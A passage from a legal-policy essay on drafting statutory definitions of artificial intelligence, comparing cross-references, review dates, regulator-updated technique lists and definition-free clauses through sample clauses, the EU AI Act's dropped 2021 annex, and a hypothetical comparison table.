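Garcia supports this with two older cases. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, so officials struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Early internet copyright law assumed central intermediaries that could take material down on request, which suited large platforms but not file-sharing between users. The copyright case also shows a limit of the method, because a law can assume a particular technology without naming it. The sample clause assumes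 that somebody can state the main reasons for a decision, but an employer that rents an opaque agent may be unable to do so.

General wording also leaves more for regulators and courts to decide. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* (2025) finds that the AI Act would have been badly out of date without its special rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy at first opposed a tiered version of those rules as a breach of technology neutrality. Garcia does not claim that neutral drafting always works, and accepts that many laws need a definition.

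One way to limit the risks is for laws to share a core definition and for each law to add its own filter. California's committee had this method in mind, and the AI Act uses it internally.

> This Act applies to artificial intelligence that an employer uses to choose between job applicants. "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in section 2 of the Research Act, as amended from time to time. This Act does not apply to a tool that only checks whether an application is complete. The employer must tell the applicant.

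One way to limit the risks is to combine a static reference with a review date. The article on technology neutrality suggests sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It also draws on the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argued in 2010 that laws tied to a particular technology have a democratic advantage because legislators have to return to them. A review date is a milder way to make legislators return to a law, since the legal duty stays in force if they are late.

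> "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in section 2 of the Research Act as it stood on 1 January 2027. An employer that uses artificial intelligence to decide a job application must tell the applicant. The Labour Committee must review this definition by 1 January 2030 and publish its findings.

This duty is weak because a committee can meet it by writing two paragraphs that report no problems. A sunset clause would force a decision, but applicants would lose their protection if the legislature was too busy to act that year.

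*A list that a regulator updates.* The law names techniques in a schedule, and an official can change the schedule without a new act:

> "Covered tool" means software that uses a technique listed in Schedule 1. The Labour Commissioner may amend Schedule 1 by regulation after a public consultation. An employer that uses a covered tool to decide a job application must tell the applicant.

The EU came close to adopting a definition of this kind.

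### The technique list in the EU's 2021 draft

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to define an AI system as software that could generate certain outputs for human-defined objectives and that somebody had developed with a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
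- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The definition's general wording was meant to be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible, and its list of techniques and approaches was meant to provide legal certainty. Article 4 of the draft let the Commission amend the list by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself but the European Parliament or the Council can block. New entries had to have characteristics "similar to the techniques and approaches listed therein". On its face, this requirement excluded techniques unlike any on the list, which are the ones most likely to make it out of date.

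According to Poretschkin, the main criticism was that the annex's list of techniques covered a great deal of conventional software. Poland and Czechia wanted regression removed. Slovakia doubted that anyone could name a real AI system that used only the statistical techniques in the third group, and asked for an example. Portugal pointed out that the annex's title, which referred to AI techniques, could not limit "logic-based approaches" to those used in AI. The draft defined AI by the techniques in the annex, so using the title to narrow them would be circular.

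Others objected to who would control the list. Denmark was sceptical of defining AI in an annex that officials could update, and Czechia wanted the whole definition in the enacting text. Jean-Paul Garraud, a member of the European Parliament, proposed that only ordinary legislation should change the list (Parltrack, *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Scholars whom Poretschkin cites warned that a list might leave out future techniques and that the Commission might not update it fast enough.

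By late 2022 the member states, in the Council of the EU, had agreed to delete both the annex and the power to amend it, and to limit the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council said it wanted clear criteria for telling AI from "more classical software systems". It left the Commission a smaller power to specify and update techniques within those two families through implementing acts. BusinessEurope (2022), a lobby group for employers, praised the Council's decisions on the definition. The final Act has neither the annex's list nor this smaller power, and relies on the word "infers" instead.

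The list settled whether the definition covered regression, because "statistical approaches" plainly included it. Its critics rarely mentioned this merit. Governments disliked the answer, and the replacement text leaves the question open. The breadth of the third group was more of a problem than the use of a list, though the objections about speed and democratic control would also apply to a shorter list.

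The EU has since kept powers to update the filters but not the definition. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses. Under the July 2026 amendment, it may also limit some of the AI Act's duties for products whose own rules protect people equally well (Council of the European Union, 2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among these products. A mistake in adjusting the duties for lifts would affect only lifts, whereas a mistake in the definition would affect everything the Act covers and every law that borrows from it.

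### Three events

Suppose the state has enacted one of the six clauses, and three things happen.

1. *Lawmakers amend the source.* To keep grants for new research, they exclude "long-established statistical methods" from the Research Act's definition. Many employers rank applicants with a regression formula.
2. *A court narrows the source.* In a case about grant fraud, it holds that a program does not "infer" if a person can read and follow its rules. Other employers rank applicants with a short decision tree that fits on one page.
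3. *A new kind of agent appears.* It uses a technique that no law has listed, and it never ranks anyone. It talks to applicants one by one and hires the first suitable person who accepts the terms.

| Drafting method | Source amended | Court narrows source | New agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic reference alone | Regression drops out | Decision tree drops out | Covered | The state's labour policy depends on decisions about grants |
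| Terms specific to the risk | No change | No change | **Doubtful**: it may not "score, rank or filter" | A new definition to write, and later repair, for each law |
| No definition of AI | No change | No change | Covered | The duty extends to every rejection, including those by people alone |
| Shared core with a filter | Regression drops out | Decision tree drops out | Covered | Drafting a filter each time; it cannot restore what the core loses |
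| Static reference with a review date | No change | Decision tree drops out | Covered | Readers have to find an old text; the review may be a formality |
| Regulator's own list | No change | No change | Missed until the regulator adds it | Expert staff, delay, and less control by the legislature |

The shared core with a filter, which defenders of a single definition usually recommend, does no better here than the bare reference. A filter protects a law when the source definition is too broad, but both changes made the source too narrow. A drafter can fix this by adding a sentence: "It also applies to any other software that an employer uses for that purpose." But then the core no longer affects which software the law covers, as Garcia suspected.

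Freezing the reference stops the amendment but not the ruling, which settles what the frozen words have meant all along.

The agent is hard to cover under the two methods that describe tools most exactly. It is debatable whether it "filters" applicants, since it turns away everyone who comes after the first acceptance. A legislature could have avoided the doubt by writing "software that helps to choose between job applicants". Specific terms work better when they describe the decision rather than how current products make it. Under the regulator's list, an employer can use the agent without telling anyone until somebody updates the schedule.

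Only the clause without any definition of AI still works after all three events, but the example favours it, because applicants have much the same interest in an explanation whether software or a manager rejected them. The clause also creates the most work. A café owner who turns down forty people for one job has to write forty explanations, even though no software was involved. And some laws have to define AI, such as one that requires a quarterly count of layoffs due to AI or one that places a duty on developers of the largest models. For those laws, a definition written for the purpose is probably the safest choice. Where an existing definition already fits, a static reference to it with a serious review is a tolerable second choice.

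The ranking would also change if lawmakers amended the source to repair a defect, such as the phrase "human-defined objectives". The dynamic reference would carry the repair into every borrowing law at once. The other methods would need a separate amendment or a decision by the regulator, unless their wording had avoided the defect from the start. A legislature that trusts whoever controls the source, and expects more repairs than accidents, has a reasonable case for using a dynamic reference. That is more plausible when the same committee is responsible for both laws.

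### A public list of borrowers

One safeguard works with any of these methods and costs little. Someone keeps a public list of the laws that use a definition, and legislators check it before they amend the source:

> The Legislative Counsel must publish a list of every provision that refers to or repeats the definition in section 2, and update it each year. No committee may approve a bill that amends section 2 until it has published an assessment of the bill's effect on each listed provision.

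California has already done most of this work. Before AB 2885 passed, its author went through the state's codes and added the definition only where it affected a law's scope. For example, the author did not add it to a section praising a federal brain-research programme, because the section mentions AI but doesn't depend on what the term means.

Keeping such a list complete is harder. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2885* gives the five sections that the act amended, but a list drawn from one act cannot show later copies of its wording. The California Legislature's AB 316, for example, repeats the words without a cross-reference, so a search for section numbers would miss it. A search for a distinctive phrase, such as "infer from the input it receives", would find it and most other copies, because people who copy a definition seldom change much.

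Lawmakers who borrow a definition can also monitor its source for changes. Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a recital asking the Commission to talk to the OECD and similar bodies if those bodies changed their definitions of an AI system (the text is in Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*). This would have made the Commission responsible for noticing such changes. But it would have helped only one borrower, whereas a list of the laws that use a definition, kept at the source, would help every borrower. Neither measure prevents a court from narrowing a definition, although after a ruling the list would show the legislature which laws to check.

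California may soon need its own list. In 2024 the committee's staff pointed out that the section chosen for the state's definition was due to expire in 2029, and suggested moving the definition or changing the date. If the section expires, the old wording would probably still apply in the other four laws under California's case law on references to a numbered section, but anyone who looked up the definition would find a section no longer in force.
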